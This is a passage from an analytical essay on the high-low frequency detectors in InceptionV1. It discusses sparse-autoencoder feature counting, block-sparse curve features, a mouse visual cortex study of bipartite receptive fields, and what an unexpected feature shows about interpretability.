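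The records also show what kind of rotational symmetry a feature has. A line feature matches itself after half a turn, but a curve feature does so only after a full turn. High-low frequency detectors should behave like curves, because half a turn swaps their fine and coarse sides. Boundary detectors that ignore polarity should behave more like lines. Gorton cites high-low frequency detectors as an example of a rotating family, but she applied the method to mixed3b, the layer after theirs, and her detailed results concern other features.

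### Why counting features is difficult

Gorton's additional curve detectors could mean that the family has more members than anyone had noticed, or that orientation is continuous and a larger set of features divides it more finely. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) studied this problem by training sparse autoencoders on artificial data. The data were points around a circle, which a single angle describes completely. The autoencoders could slightly lower their loss by covering the circle with more features, each active on a smaller part of it.

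A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an autoencoder has $n$ evenly spaced directions around a circle of radius 1 and uses only the nearest one for each point. The worst-placed points lie halfway between two directions, and the squared error there is

$$\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi}{n}\right)$$

This is about 0.15 for 8 directions, 0.04 for 15 and 0.01 for 30. Adding directions always helps, but by less each time, so the number of features depends on how many the researcher provides and how strongly the penalty limits them. It does not measure how many separate things the network represents, which in this case is only one.

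### Curves as one continuous feature

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, apply this idea to the curve detectors of InceptionV1. Nick Cammarata, the first author of the original study of those neurons, is among the authors. They replace single directions with blocks, each of which contains several directions. The layer's activity becomes a sum over a few active blocks:

$$x \approx \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

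$D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$, $z_g$ lists one coordinate for each direction, and $S$ is the set of active blocks. The version used for the curves keeps a fixed number of blocks, those with the longest $z_g$, and sets the others to zero. The length of $z_g$ measures how strongly the feature is present, and its coordinates identify the variant. The method limits how many features are active at once but lets each vary freely.

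The team showed InceptionV1 drawings of curves at every angle, and a single block with 16 directions stayed active for all of them. As the curve turned, the block's contribution to the layer's activity traced a closed loop. On this interpretation, the known curve neurons and Gorton's additional features are all parts of one continuous curve feature. Fel and colleagues call the large number of curve features in ordinary autoencoders an artefact of the method, "not a property of the network".

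They support this with a test on artificial data built from known shapes such as circles and spheres. Their three block methods recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each shape's contribution, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. In DINOv3, a newer vision transformer, blocks of two to four directions also gave a shorter description of the activity than single directions did. The artificial test shows that blocks work well when activity is a sum of such shapes. The team states that it is a hypothesis that InceptionV1's activity has this form.

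The finding about curves is also less surprising than it may seem. If a family of neurons has overlapping preferred angles, its combined activity changes gradually as the stimulus turns and returns to its starting point after a full turn, so it must trace a closed loop. A block with 16 directions can hold such a loop, or many separate detectors. The result simplifies the description of the family by showing that one block is enough, but it doesn't show that later layers use the family as a single feature.

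The team also split the loop into components that repeat once, twice and three times per turn, which account for 59%, 18% and 12% of its variation. The component that repeats twice is the same for a curve and that curve turned upside down, and the team suggests that neurons that respond alike to both read from it. To check that the faster components were not noise, they replaced everything except the slowest component with random noise of equal strength and repeated the analysis. Each of the faster components then accounted for only 0.04% of the variation.

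This rules out noise, but the faster components may simply come from the shape of the neurons' responses rather than from extra information about curves. Suppose each neuron in an evenly spaced family responds as $\max(0, \cos(\theta - \theta_d))$, where $\theta$ is the angle of the stimulus and $\theta_d$ is the angle the neuron prefers. These neurons encode only the angle, but because the ReLU cuts off the negative half of each cosine, about 15% of the loop's variation is in the component that repeats twice and 84% is in the one that repeats once. Narrower responses generally put more of the variation into the faster components. The presence of these components therefore doesn't show that later neurons use them, though they may.

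### Fifteen neurons, perhaps one feature

*Structuring Sparsity* does not analyse the high-low frequency detectors, so whether one block would capture them is untested. Their tuning curves already imply that their combined activity forms a loop, as it would for any family with similar tuning curves.

Their weights give a further reason to think that they might belong together. The spatial patterns resemble Sobel filters, and a Sobel filter for any angle is approximately a mixture of the horizontal and the vertical one. If the resemblance were exact and every detector had the same overall strength, the total of detector $d$ before the ReLU would be

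$$t_d = g_x\cos\theta_d + g_y\sin\theta_d + b_d$$

Here $g_x$ measures how much coarser the texture becomes from left to right, $g_y$ does the same from top to bottom, $\theta_d$ is the detector's preferred direction, and $b_d$ is its constant. All fifteen neurons would then depend on the same two numbers, $g_x$ and $g_y$. Together, these describe an arrow that points in the direction of the change and whose length is the change's strength. It would be natural to call the arrow one feature with two dimensions.

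In principle, four neurons could represent the two numbers, one each for texture that becomes coarser to the right, left, top and bottom. The network has fifteen, perhaps because a neuron in the next layer can only add up weighted inputs. A boundary detector for a narrow range of angles is easier to build from a detector already tuned to that range than from a few broadly tuned ones. The individual neurons may therefore matter to the calculation even if they all describe one continuous property.

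The real weights only approximate this scheme, and the many small weights could add something specific to particular neurons. Researchers could test this by training a block-sparse model on all of mixed3a and showing the network the rotating striped patterns. If one block stayed active at every angle, that would support the single-feature interpretation. If different blocks were active at different angles, or if some neurons also contributed to blocks unrelated to frequency, the family would be less uniform than the 2021 article suggests.

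Fifteen is therefore safest as a count of neurons. If the detectors are treated as one feature, the 6% of mixed3a that they make up measures how much of the layer that feature occupies, not how many features there are. The individual neurons would still respond to the same things.

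## Evidence from the mouse visual cortex

An animal's brain is a more independent test of universality than another network trained on photographs. In 2020, Olah and colleagues imagined that researchers might find a feature in artificial networks that was unknown in biology, and that neuroscientists might then find it in brains. They wrote that such a successful prediction would be "extremely strong evidence for the universality hypothesis", and added that some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

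High-low frequency detectors would be a case of a feature discovered in an artificial network before it was found in a brain. Curve detectors and multimodal neurons were discovered in the opposite order. Neuroscientists knew of curve detectors before the Clarity team studied them in InceptionV1. Multimodal neurons respond to the same subject in different forms, such as a photograph and a written name. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah says that researchers had seen them only in humans before his team found them in CLIP, a network that matches images with captions.

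*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran et al., 2026) describes neurons in the first cortical area that processes vision. These neurons respond most strongly when one part of their receptive field contains fine texture and the other contains a coarser pattern. Ding, Tran and colleagues wrote that this property "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors of artificial networks.

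### A network that predicts mouse neurons

A program can calculate how each pixel affects an artificial neuron but not a living one, and an experimenter can show an animal only a few thousand images in a session. Ding and colleagues therefore trained an artificial network to imitate the mouse neurons, used it to search for interesting images, and showed those images to the same mice.

They first showed awake mice 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet, each for half a second. The mice carried a gene for a protein that glows when a neuron is active, so a microscope could record thousands of neurons at once. They then trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to a photograph. The network uses the same three convolutional layers for every neuron, with a separate set of weights to predict each neuron's response from their output. Other parts of the model correct for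 eye movements, running speed and pupil size.

To test the model, the team used 100 photographs that it had shown ten times each and left out of the training. A living neuron responds somewhat differently each time it receives the same image, so even a perfect model could not match its recorded responses exactly. The team allowed for this by dividing the correlation between predicted and recorded responses by the highest correlation that the noise permits:

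$$\text{CC}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\text{CC}_{\text{abs}}}{\text{CC}_{\text{max}}}$$

A correlation of 0.57 with a ceiling of 0.80, for example, gives a normalised correlation of 0.71, which was the median over 33,714 neurons from 14 mice. The square of 0.71 is about 0.5, so for a typical neuron the model captured roughly half of the variation that the photographs could explain. That is as good as other leading models of this area, but the neurons' responses to an unusual image could still differ considerably from the model's predictions.

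### Twenty different images for each neuron

For each neuron, the team first generated the image that most excites its counterpart in the model, by the same kind of optimisation that produces feature visualisations. It then made 20 copies, added different noise to each, and optimised them together to be as different as possible while still exciting the neuron strongly. The program minimised

$$L = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \max\!\left(0.85 - \frac{r_i}{r_{\text{best}}},\; 0\right) - \lambda \min_{i \neq j} d(I_i, I_j)$$

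Here $r_i$ is the predicted response to image $I_i$, $r_{\text{best}}$ is the predicted response to the best image, and $d$ is the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images. The first term is zero once every image reaches 85% of the best response. The second rewards pushing apart the two most similar images, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that reward. The team calls the results varied exciting inputs.

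The choice of distance affects what the method can find. If black and white stripes move sideways by the width of one stripe, every pixel switches between black and white, so the pixel distance is at its maximum. The diversity term that Schubert and colleagues used on InceptionV1 would barely change, because it largely ignores position. The mouse experiment was therefore well suited to finding neurons that tolerate shifts, unlike the InceptionV1 images.

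The team checked the whole procedure by running it on simulated neurons with known properties. Textbooks describe two main types of neuron in the primary visual cortex. Simple cells respond to an edge or stripes at a particular angle and position, while complex cells respond to a particular angle regardless of the stripes' exact position. As expected, the 20 images for a simulated simple cell were nearly identical, and those for a simulated complex cell showed the same stripes in shifted positions.

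The team then tested the images on the real neurons they were made for. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images evoked on average 75% of the response to the best image; the model had predicted 85%. The team also made control images that were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied images were. Controls with random changes evoked only 55% of the response to the varied images, and controls taken from natural photographs evoked 63%, so the varied images did not work merely because they resembled the best image.

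The differences between the images were large enough for a mouse to see. A simple classifier could tell from the recorded population's activity which of two varied images the mouse was looking at, with a median accuracy of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. A single neuron can thus respond strongly to both images while the population around it responds differently to each.

### A receptive field in two parts

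For many neurons, one part of the receptive field contained different pieces of what looked like a single texture across the 20 images, while the rest hardly changed. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. A hypothetical neuron of this kind might respond about equally to any piece of a speckled texture on the right, but respond less if a dark bar on the left moved from one exact position.

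To test this description, the team built new images from it:

$$I = m_V T + m_F B$$

$T$ is a randomly chosen piece of a texture that the program optimised for the neuron, and $B$ is the neuron's best image. The mask $m_V$ keeps only the variable part of the receptive field, and $m_F$ keeps only the fixed part. In the mice, these images evoked 86% of the response to the original varied images. Images that filled the whole receptive field with the optimised texture evoked only 31%, so these neurons need a particular pattern in the fixed part to respond strongly.

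Other experiments in the mice removed or replaced one part of the best image at a time. Blanking out the variable part reduced the response to 33%. Blanking out the fixed part reduced it to 74%, though the method left some of that part visible and so probably understated its importance. Filling the fixed part with random pieces of photographs reduced the response to 55%. Using a texture optimised for a different neuron reduced it to 74%, which suggests that the texture matters but that a neuron responds fairly well to more than one.

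The better evidence for the two-part description comes from comparing it with alternatives, because the procedure divides every receptive field in two. One alternative treated both parts as textures that could shift, and another blended a fixed pattern and a texture across the whole receptive field. Both produced images that looked less like the original varied images and excited the neurons less. Electrode recordings in six more mice gave similar measures of invariance, so the microscope probably did not mix up the signals of neighbouring cells.

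Bipartite neurons don't form a sharply separate class. On the team's index of how much of the receptive field tolerates shifts, the median was 0.53 for simulated simple cells, 0.65 for mouse neurons and 0.87 for simulated complex cells. The related measure of how varied the 20 images are ranged continuously from one extreme to the other. The number of mouse neurons counted as bipartite would therefore depend on the cutoff.

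### Fine detail on one side

The link with high-low frequency detectors comes from a further analysis of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons from six mice. The texture in the variable part had a higher median spatial frequency than the pattern in the fixed part for about 77% of them, and a lower one for about 5%. The simulated simple and complex cells showed only marginal differences, so the optimisation procedure doesn't seem to create the bias.

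This alone does not make the neurons detectors of frequency contrast, because any neuron that responds to different patterns in two places is likely to respond to a somewhat higher frequency in one of them. The unexpected result was how consistently the finer pattern appeared in the part that tolerates shifts. In the team's later tests, "high frequency" meant patterns that repeat every 6 to 16 degrees of the visual field, which is coarser than the fine detail a person sees. A fist at arm's length covers about 10 degrees.

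The team also used pieces of natural photographs to vary the frequency in one part at a time, and recorded the model's responses. Responses tended to be stronger when the variable part had higher frequency for 65% of neurons, and when the fixed part had lower frequency for 79%. The median correlations were only 0.09 and −0.14, so frequency explained at most about 2% of the variation in a typical neuron's predicted response to these pieces. The rest depended on other properties of the pattern.

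To test whether the neurons respond to the borders of objects, the team used 11,788 photographs of birds in which people had marked the bird's outline. The team cut more than a million patches from these photographs and found the 100 that most excite each neuron in the model. The bird's outline matched the division of the receptive field better in these patches than in random ones for 51% of neurons, and worse for 5%.

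A final test separated the cues that mark a border. The team kept the birds' outlines but filled each bird and its background with stripes of the same average brightness and contrast. It made two million images of each of four kinds, then found the single patch that the model predicted would excite each neuron most.

| Difference between bird and background | Share of neurons with their best patch here |
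|---|---|
| None (the same stripes throughout) | 0.9% |
| Angle of the stripes only | 21.6% |
| Spatial frequency only | 39.2% |
| Both | 38.3% |

If the kind of image made no difference, each row would have about 25%. The best patch came from images with a difference in frequency for 77.5% of neurons (50% expected by chance), and from images with a difference in angle for 59.9%. For 83% of simulated simple cells and 75% of simulated complex cells, the best patch came from images with no border. The fine stripes usually fell on the variable part of the receptive field whether they filled the bird or the background, so the neurons in the model respond to the frequency of the stripes rather than to the bird.

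The percentages are based only on which patch excited each neuron most. A neuron that responds 1% more to its best frequency border than to its best uniform stripes counts the same as one that responds only to frequency borders. The test therefore supports a widespread preference for frequency borders but doesn't show how selective the neurons are.

### What the mice confirmed and what only the model showed

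In *How mice see* (2026), a University of Göttingen press release about the study, the neuroscientist Alexander Ecker says the predicted images "are not fantasies of our AI model", because experiments in living mice confirmed them. The experiments did confirm the exciting images and the division into two parts. But the team didn't show the mice the striped birds or the most exciting patches of bird photographs, and all the results about borders are predictions of the model. The 77% figure has some experimental support, because although the team measured it on images from the model, mice had responded strongly to images of the same type.

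There is good evidence that the strong preference for borders comes largely from the mouse recordings. The team trained networks of the same design on simulated cells' responses to ImageNet photographs, and those networks did not show the preference. This comparison matters because the model is itself a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs. If such networks tend to develop high-low frequency detectors, the model could have developed them on its own, and it would be a mistake to attribute them to the mice.

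A smaller doubt is whether the model's predictions hold for images unlike the ordinary photographs it was trained on, such as a bird-shaped patch of stripes. The model did predict responses to the optimised images well (the median correlation was about 0.75), and those are unusual too. But showing the striped birds to mice would test directly whether frequency borders excite the neurons as much as the model predicts.

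### How close the parallel is

Both systems have neurons that respond to finer patterns on one side of their receptive field and coarser patterns on the other, and in both the strongest responses often occur at the borders of objects. The stripes in the bird images had equal contrast, so a difference in contrast cannot explain the model's preference for frequency borders. Whether the artificial detectors merely compare contrast is still an open question.

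*High-Low Frequency Detectors* does not describe one side of the artificial detectors as fixed and the other as tolerant of shifts, as the mouse description does. If the HF-factor and the LF-factor respond to fine and coarse texture in general, moving either texture sideways should change the response only a little. In the mouse, allowing both parts to shift gave a worse description. This may be a real difference between the systems, or the coarse side of the artificial detectors may be less tolerant of shifts than anyone has noticed. Running the mouse team's procedure on mixed3a 136, which requires no animals, would probably show which explanation is right.

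The artificial detectors are also a small family, 15 of 256 neurons, whereas three quarters of the mouse neurons preferred finer detail in the variable part. This preference looks more like a general tendency of the area than a dedicated detector. The InceptionV1 detectors cover all angles, with both polarities at similar orientations, and the mouse article does not report whether the mouse neurons do the same. Someone could check by recording the direction from the fine part to the coarse part for each neuron in the existing images.

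The mouse provides much weaker evidence for the universality of circuits. Ding and colleagues combined their method with MICrONS, a dataset that records both the activity of neurons in one mouse and the connections between them. They examined 706 connected pairs and found that the receiving neuron tends to be more tolerant of changes than the neuron that feeds it. The average increase on their index was 0.16, compared with 0.14 for pairs that were close enough to connect but had not. This small difference fits the old idea that the brain builds tolerant neurons from less tolerant ones, but it does not show inputs arranged like the HF-factor and the LF-factor in InceptionV1. The team expects more complete maps of the connections to allow tests of how a neuron's inputs jointly produce its two parts.

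The choice of species also limits the parallel. *On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex* (2025) notes that the images that most strongly excite mouse neurons suggest that complex features appear earlier in the visual pathway in mice than in primates. A similar neuron in a monkey or a person might therefore lie in a later area or not exist. Ding and colleagues call for a comparison with other species such as monkeys.

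Even so, mice can provide evidence that another image classifier could not, because they don't learn to see from labelled photographs. If their neurons really do respond to changes in spatial frequency, such a feature can develop without ImageNet or the blurred backgrounds of photographs.

### Whether the networks predicted the result

The events happened in the order Olah and colleagues had hoped for, but the 2020 remark was hardly a prediction. It reported a suggestion by unnamed neuroscientists and didn't specify a species, brain area or measurement that would count as success. For the remark to come true, the feature also had to be previously unknown in biology. Bipartite invariance was new according to Ding and colleagues, but neuroscientists had long studied how animals and people detect borders defined by texture.

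Researchers from the two lines of work were also in contact. In their 2020 essay, Olah and colleagues thank Sophia Sanborn for her "deep engagement" with possible links between their work and neuroscience, and she later co-wrote the 2026 article. She is not listed on the first preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2023), which already had the two-part receptive field in its title. This contact could have influenced which further analyses the mouse team ran and how it interpreted them, but not how the mice responded. The method for generating varied images also doesn't require anyone to have frequency borders in mind.

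The team's wording became more cautious between preprint and publication. In the abstract of a later preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), they wrote that similar patterns strongly activate some units in artificial networks, which they took to suggest that "universal visual representations" govern both biological and artificial systems. The published article's abstract omits this. In the discussion, they wrote only that the property may be common to biological and artificial vision, citing Schubert and colleagues for the comparison. The main text reports no measurements on InceptionV1, so the parallel rests on a resemblance between separate descriptions of the mouse neurons and the network's units.

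The mouse study therefore makes the universality of high-low frequency detectors more plausible, but it is not the "extremely strong evidence" that Olah and colleagues had in mind. A direct comparison would show the same striped images to the mice and the artificial neurons and measure their responses in the same way. As of October 2026, no other laboratory appears to have published a replication, although the team has made its data public.

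## The argument from surprise: what an unexpected feature proves

If the Clarity team had set out to look for high-low frequency detectors, finding them would have been a modest result about one network. Because the team did not, the discovery can serve as an argument about interpretability in general. Neither *Zoom In* nor *High-Low Frequency Detectors* states the argument formally, but it requires three premises:

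1. The researchers did not expect the feature.
2. The feature is really in the network, and the researchers described it correctly.
3. Their methods did not put it there.

If all three are true, interpretability can reveal something a network has learned that the researchers had not thought of.

This conclusion concerns what can happen. One good case refutes the view that researchers only ever find what they expect, but it says almost nothing about how often they find anything else. That rate would be

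$$r = \frac{\text{unexpected features the researchers found}}{\text{unexpected features the network contains}}$$

The survey of InceptionV1 found perhaps a handful of kinds of unexpected feature, but nobody knows how many the network contains. If it contains ten, the survey found a good share of them, and if it contains a thousand, the survey found less than 1%. The detectors are therefore evidence that inspection can find unexpected features, but not that it usually does.

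### Unexpected by whom

A feature might be unexpected by the team that found it, undocumented in machine learning, or unknown to science. *Strong Novelty Regained*, Champion's philosophical article about what machine learning contributes to science, uses a similar distinction from Margaret Boden's work on creativity. An idea is psychologically novel if it is new to the person who has it, and historically novel if nobody has had it before.

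The only evidence that the detectors were new to the team is its own account, written after the discovery. The team published no list of predicted features before the survey, so nobody can compare its expectations with its findings. We have little reason to doubt the account, because people who know how something turned out tend to think they saw it coming, and faulty memory would probably have made the detectors seem less surprising. But a surprising discovery also makes a better story, and the wording varies. The introduction to *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes a feature the team would not have expected, while the conclusion describes one it "didn't necessarily expect".

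How surprising the feature is also depends on how generally one describes it. Few researchers would have been surprised that a network trained to recognise objects uses texture to find their edges. Hardly anyone would have predicted the more specific finding, a family of fifteen neurons that each compare fine and coarse texture in their own direction. If the team had written down its predictions beforehand, we could tell which of these it had failed to foresee.

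The feature was new, or nearly new, to machine learning. Entezari and Bair reported blur-contrast boundary units the year before *Zoom In*, so the Clarity team may not have been the first to document the feature in a trained network.

Engineers had also built a related idea into programs by hand. In *Learning to Detect Natural Image Boundaries Using Local Brightness, Color, and Texture Cues*, Martin, Fowlkes and Malik (2004) placed a small disc at each point of a photograph, divided it in half at a chosen angle, and measured how much the textures of the two halves differ. They called this measure a texture gradient and treated a large value as evidence of a boundary at that angle. The measure is the same whichever half has the finer texture, so it has no polarity. In this respect it is more like the boundary detectors in mixed3b, which weight both polarities similarly, than like a high-low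 frequency detector.

### What vision scientists already knew

Vision scientists call a boundary second-order if the two sides have the same average brightness but differ in some property of their pattern, such as its contrast or its spatial frequency. The usual explanation of how people see such boundaries is the filter-rectify-filter model, which *Human Texture Vision as Multi-Order Spectral Analysis* describes as the most influential model of its kind. According to *Task-dependent contribution to edge-based versus region-based texture perception*, the first set of filters detects the small elements of the texture. The next step makes all the filters' outputs positive, for example by dropping minus signs or by squaring. A second set of larger filters then detects how the strength of these outputs changes across the image. In symbols,

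$$R = g * \lvert f * I\rvert$$

where $I$ is the image, $f$ is a small filter, $g$ is a larger one, and $*$ means sliding the filter across the image.

A row of eight pixels shows why the middle step is necessary. Suppose the brightness is 70, 30, 70, 30 on the left and 50, 50, 50, 50 on the right. Both halves average 50, so an ordinary edge detector that compares the averages gives zero. Suppose also that the first filter measures each pixel's difference from 50. This gives +20, −20, +20, −20 on the left and four zeros on the right, so the two halves still have the same total. Dropping the minus signs changes the left half to 20, 20, 20, 20 and leaves the right half at zero. The second filter then subtracts the right total from the left total and gets 80, which indicates a boundary.

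InceptionV1 does much the same thing. Neurons in conv2d2 respond to fine or coarse texture, the ReLU removes negative values, and a high-low frequency detector applies something like a Sobel filter to the result. The ReLU is not quite the same as dropping a minus sign, but two neurons with opposite weights can together produce the same effect, because

$$\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x) = \lvert x\rvert$$

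The main difference is that the basic model uses one kind of texture filter, while the detectors subtract a map of coarse texture from a map of fine texture. This is a small extension. *Modeling second-order boundary perception* suggests that natural boundaries, where several cues differ between the two sides, may require a wider variety of filters at both stages. Someone who knew the model could have designed a high-low frequency detector on paper.

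Kingdom and Keeble (2000), in *Luminance spatial frequency differences facilitate the segmentation of superimposed textures*, had also found that differences in spatial frequency help people separate two overlapping textures. The textures did not meet at a border, so the task is not quite the one the detectors perform.

Work on figure and ground is more relevant. When two regions share a border, people usually see one as an object in front (the figure) and the other as background (the ground). In *Spatial and temporal frequency in figure-ground organization* (1989), Klymenko, Weisstein and colleagues divided a circle into eight slices and filled alternate slices with fine and coarse stripes. Either set of slices could look like a cross in front of the other. Each person first adjusted the stripes until the fine and coarse ones appeared to have equal contrast, then watched each pattern for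 30 seconds and moved a joystick to report which region looked in front.

Twelve people saw stripes of 1 and 4 cycles per degree of the visual field, and another twelve saw stripes of 1 and 8. The patterns were either still or flickering at one of three rates. In every condition, people on average saw the coarser region as background more than half the time. Klymenko and Weisstein had reported the same in 1986 for still patterns with 20 combinations of frequencies. Hecht and Vecera (2014) still cite this work in discussing what influences figure and ground.

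People therefore take fine detail as a sign of an object and coarse detail as a sign of background, as in a photograph with a blurred background. Klymenko and colleagues made the contrasts look equal, which also addressed the rival explanation that remains open for the artificial neurons. People use the direction of the change in detail to decide which region is the object, whereas the boundary detectors in mixed3b largely ignore it.

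Blur was a known cue to depth as well. Pentland reported in 1985 that the more a background object is blurred, the more the object in front of it seems to stand out. Blur can also help identify the kind of edge, since many shadows have soft borders. *Distinguishing shadows from surface boundaries using local achromatic cues* compared image patches where one surface hides part of another with patches containing a shadow's edge. High frequencies made up a median of 7.6% of the energy in one set of patches with partly hidden surfaces, and 6.0% in the patches with shadows. The difference is reliable but small, so frequency would be a weak cue by itself. *Encoding and estimation of first- and second-order binocular disparity in natural images* notes that texture and brightness often both change at a boundary, and that combining such cues helps locate it accurately. Layer mixed3b appears to combine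 the high-low frequency detectors with other cues in the same way.

Vision scientists were much less certain about how brains carry out the calculation. *Orientation-Cue Invariant Population Responses to Contrast-Modulated and Phase-Reversed Contour Stimuli* reports that other researchers had proposed the filter-rectify-filter model for neurons in a visual area of the cat, but that it was still unclear which neurons perform which stage. A simpler model was enough for the paper's own recordings from macaques. Ding and colleagues found the two-part neurons in mice later.

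The Clarity team partly acknowledged at the end of *High-Low Frequency Detectors* that the feature was less strange than it had seemed. They wondered whether the detectors are "so unnatural after all" and mentioned that photographers already have a word, bokeh, for the look of out-of-focus areas.

This history weakens the suggestion in *Zoom In* that the detectors are a small example of people learning a better abstraction from a network. The abstraction already existed, although the team may not have known it. The team's new finding was that training on labelled photographs can produce a whole family of neurons for this cue in an early layer, even though nobody set out to produce them. The earlier research also makes the team's description more credible, because it had independently established that the cue is real and useful. A feature with no precedent would have been a more impressive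 discovery, but we would have had less reason to believe in it.

### Whether looking created the feature

The argument works even if the team's description of the feature is not exactly right. If the detectors turned out to respond partly to differences in contrast, the label would need correcting, but the team would still have found a family of neurons it had not expected. The argument would fail only if the neurons had no consistent function, or had a familiar one that the team mistook for something new.

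A mistake of this kind is possible because one picture fits many descriptions. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, compares this to the philosopher W. V. Quine's indeterminacy of reference. Räz writes that where people see a plane, a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Similarly, a crop of a microphone in front of a blurred wall shows fine detail beside coarse detail, a sharp area beside a blurred one, and a near object beside a distant one. Räz recommends combining several methods and using synthetic images to narrow the possible descriptions. The Clarity team did this when it tested the neurons on stripes, which have no lens blur and no distance.

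Freiesleben (2023) raises a different doubt in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. He argues that optimised images look unnatural and ambiguous, which encourages people to find familiar concepts in them, and he calls this a strong confirmation bias. The team's surprise partly answers this, because someone who expects curve detectors may read curves into an unclear image, but the team had no such reason to read frequency contrast into one. That applies only to their first impression. Once they had the idea, they could be as biased towards it as towards any other, and the same team both proposed the label and tested it.

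The team also chose the tests to suit the label. The striped images vary the angle and the frequencies because the team already believed these matter. Philosophers of science have studied a related problem under the name "use novelty", which Champion explains. A fact gives a theory little support if the theorist built the theory to fit it, but a fact the theorist did not use can strongly support a theory that implies it, even if others had known the fact for years.

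By this standard, the optimised images and the photographs give the label limited support, because they suggested it. The tuning curves give it more, because nothing in the procedure guaranteed that each neuron would respond in a single range of angles, or that fifteen such ranges would cover the full circle. The evidence from the weights is harder to classify, because the survey included each neuron's connections and some of the wiring may have helped to suggest the label. But the team was surprised to find later that all the detectors draw on the same two groups of inputs, which suggests that it had not built the label around that fact.

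In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn defend this way of working more generally. They argue that a young field does not yet know which hypotheses to compare. A physicist in the 1800s who tried to explain the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics, however carefully he tested the explanations he had. Researchers therefore have to look first, and Olah and Jermyn propose a way to tell whether what they see is real. They look for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so detailed that it cannot be noise or a product of the measurement and so must come from the object under study. Hooke's drawings of cells are an example. Even if he had looked at hundreds of dull samples and published only the interesting one, chance could not have produced that picture.

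The wiring of the high-low frequency detectors has this sort of structure, because several neurons would be unlikely to have the same two groups of inputs in mirror-image patterns by chance. But structure can also come from something other than what the network learned. Olah and Jermyn give the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that supposedly influence a network's output. Some of these maps look richly structured mostly because the photograph is. Optimised images avoid this form of the problem because they start from noise, but inspecting an untrained copy of InceptionV1 in the same way would be a useful control. If people found convincing frequency detectors among its random weights, the method would be producing them.

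The signal of structure shows only that something is there. Olah and Jermyn make this point about the weights between curve detectors, whose interpretation people could still dispute. They also admit that it is exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research, but they don't think numbers are a sure protection. When they studied a change to the training of sparse autoencoders, the summary statistics looked promising, and they didn't discover that the statistics were misleading until they inspected the features.

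Other people can check the claim, which is the better reply to the charge of circular testing. Olah and colleagues write that for a small enough circuit, a statement about its behaviour becomes a question of mathematical reasoning. A sceptic with different expectations can download the weights and calculate how the detectors should respond to any image. Outside criticism had already improved the work before publication. Olah and colleagues thank Brian Wandell, a vision scientist, for challenging them in 2019 about not using tuning curves. Predictions about the effects of editing the detectors' weights would test the label most severely, but they remain untested.

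### Features that nobody would recognise

Even if all three premises hold, people may have been able to discover the feature only because it is easy to understand once someone points it out. Some features may never look simple to people, and a method that relies on people recognising what they see would miss them.

The discovery of high-low frequency detectors is evidence against the view that researchers can find only what they expect, because a well-supported report of an unexpected feature would be very unlikely if that view were true. It does not show whether some features are beyond recognition. Such a report would be quite likely whether researchers could find every feature, however strange, or only those that people recognise after seeing them.

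Networks may use some features that people would not recognise. Freiesleben discusses networks that mistake a panda for a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint for people to notice. According to a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, such mistakes can arise because networks also learn patterns that people do not use but that reliably predict the right category in ordinary photographs. To tell sweaters from shoes, for instance, a network might rely on pleats and shoelaces, as a person would, or on a texture typical of sweaters that no person would think of. Freiesleben suspects that useful concepts people do not use far outnumber those they do, and that people probably could not recognise them in optimised images.

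*Zoom In* reassures readers, from experience, that many neurons seem mysterious at first but usually have a simple explanation. A search for simple explanations would give this impression even if most neurons had none. Suppose a team is puzzled by 40 neurons, finds simple explanations for ten, and sets the others aside. Every explanation it found is simple, but that isn't evidence about the other 30. The claim should be judged by how many neurons the team left unexplained and how hard it tried. The Clarity team was fairly open about this, and its high estimate of coverage in the early layers is better evidence than the simplicity of any one feature. But the estimate counts neurons the team felt it understood, so it includes any neuron with a simple label that covers only half of what the neuron does.

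Räz's discussion suggests another way to put the objection. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the best hypothesis in a set may still be false, because the set may not include the true one. Räz applies this "bad lot" argument to programs that choose labels from a fixed list of concepts, which could not have returned this feature. A person who inspects pictures also chooses from a limited set, the descriptions that come to mind, but can add to it. Someone who knows about edges and spatial frequency can combine them into "an edge in spatial frequency", which is probably close to what happened here. This makes people better at discovery than a fixed list, but it also suggests a limit, since they can only combine ideas they already have.

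Researchers could estimate how much a survey misses by borrowing a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two teams would survey the same layer separately. If one team finds $a$ unexpected features, the other finds $b$, and $m$ are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{ab}{m}$$

If one team finds 20 features and another finds 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. This estimate assumes that every feature is equally easy to find. It can account for features the teams missed through carelessness or bad luck, but features that no person would recognise would be missing from both lists and from the estimate, so the true number could be much higher.

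One case is enough to support Schubert and colleagues' modest claim, so this objection does not weaken it, but the objection does apply to anyone who goes further and concludes that a network contains nothing stranger.

### Detecting, using and knowing

People often describe the aim of interpretability as finding out what a model knows. For high-low frequency detectors, "knows" could mean at least three things: that the network detects a change in frequency, that it uses the change, or that it has knowledge about it. A smoke alarm detects smoke, and if it is wired to a sprinkler, the building uses that signal to put out fires, but hardly anyone would say that either knows what a fire is.

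There is good evidence that the neurons detect changes in frequency, because they respond strongly to such changes and their weights explain why. The evidence that the network uses this signal is weaker. Later neurons are wired to combine it with other cues in a sensible way, but nobody has removed the detectors to see what changes.

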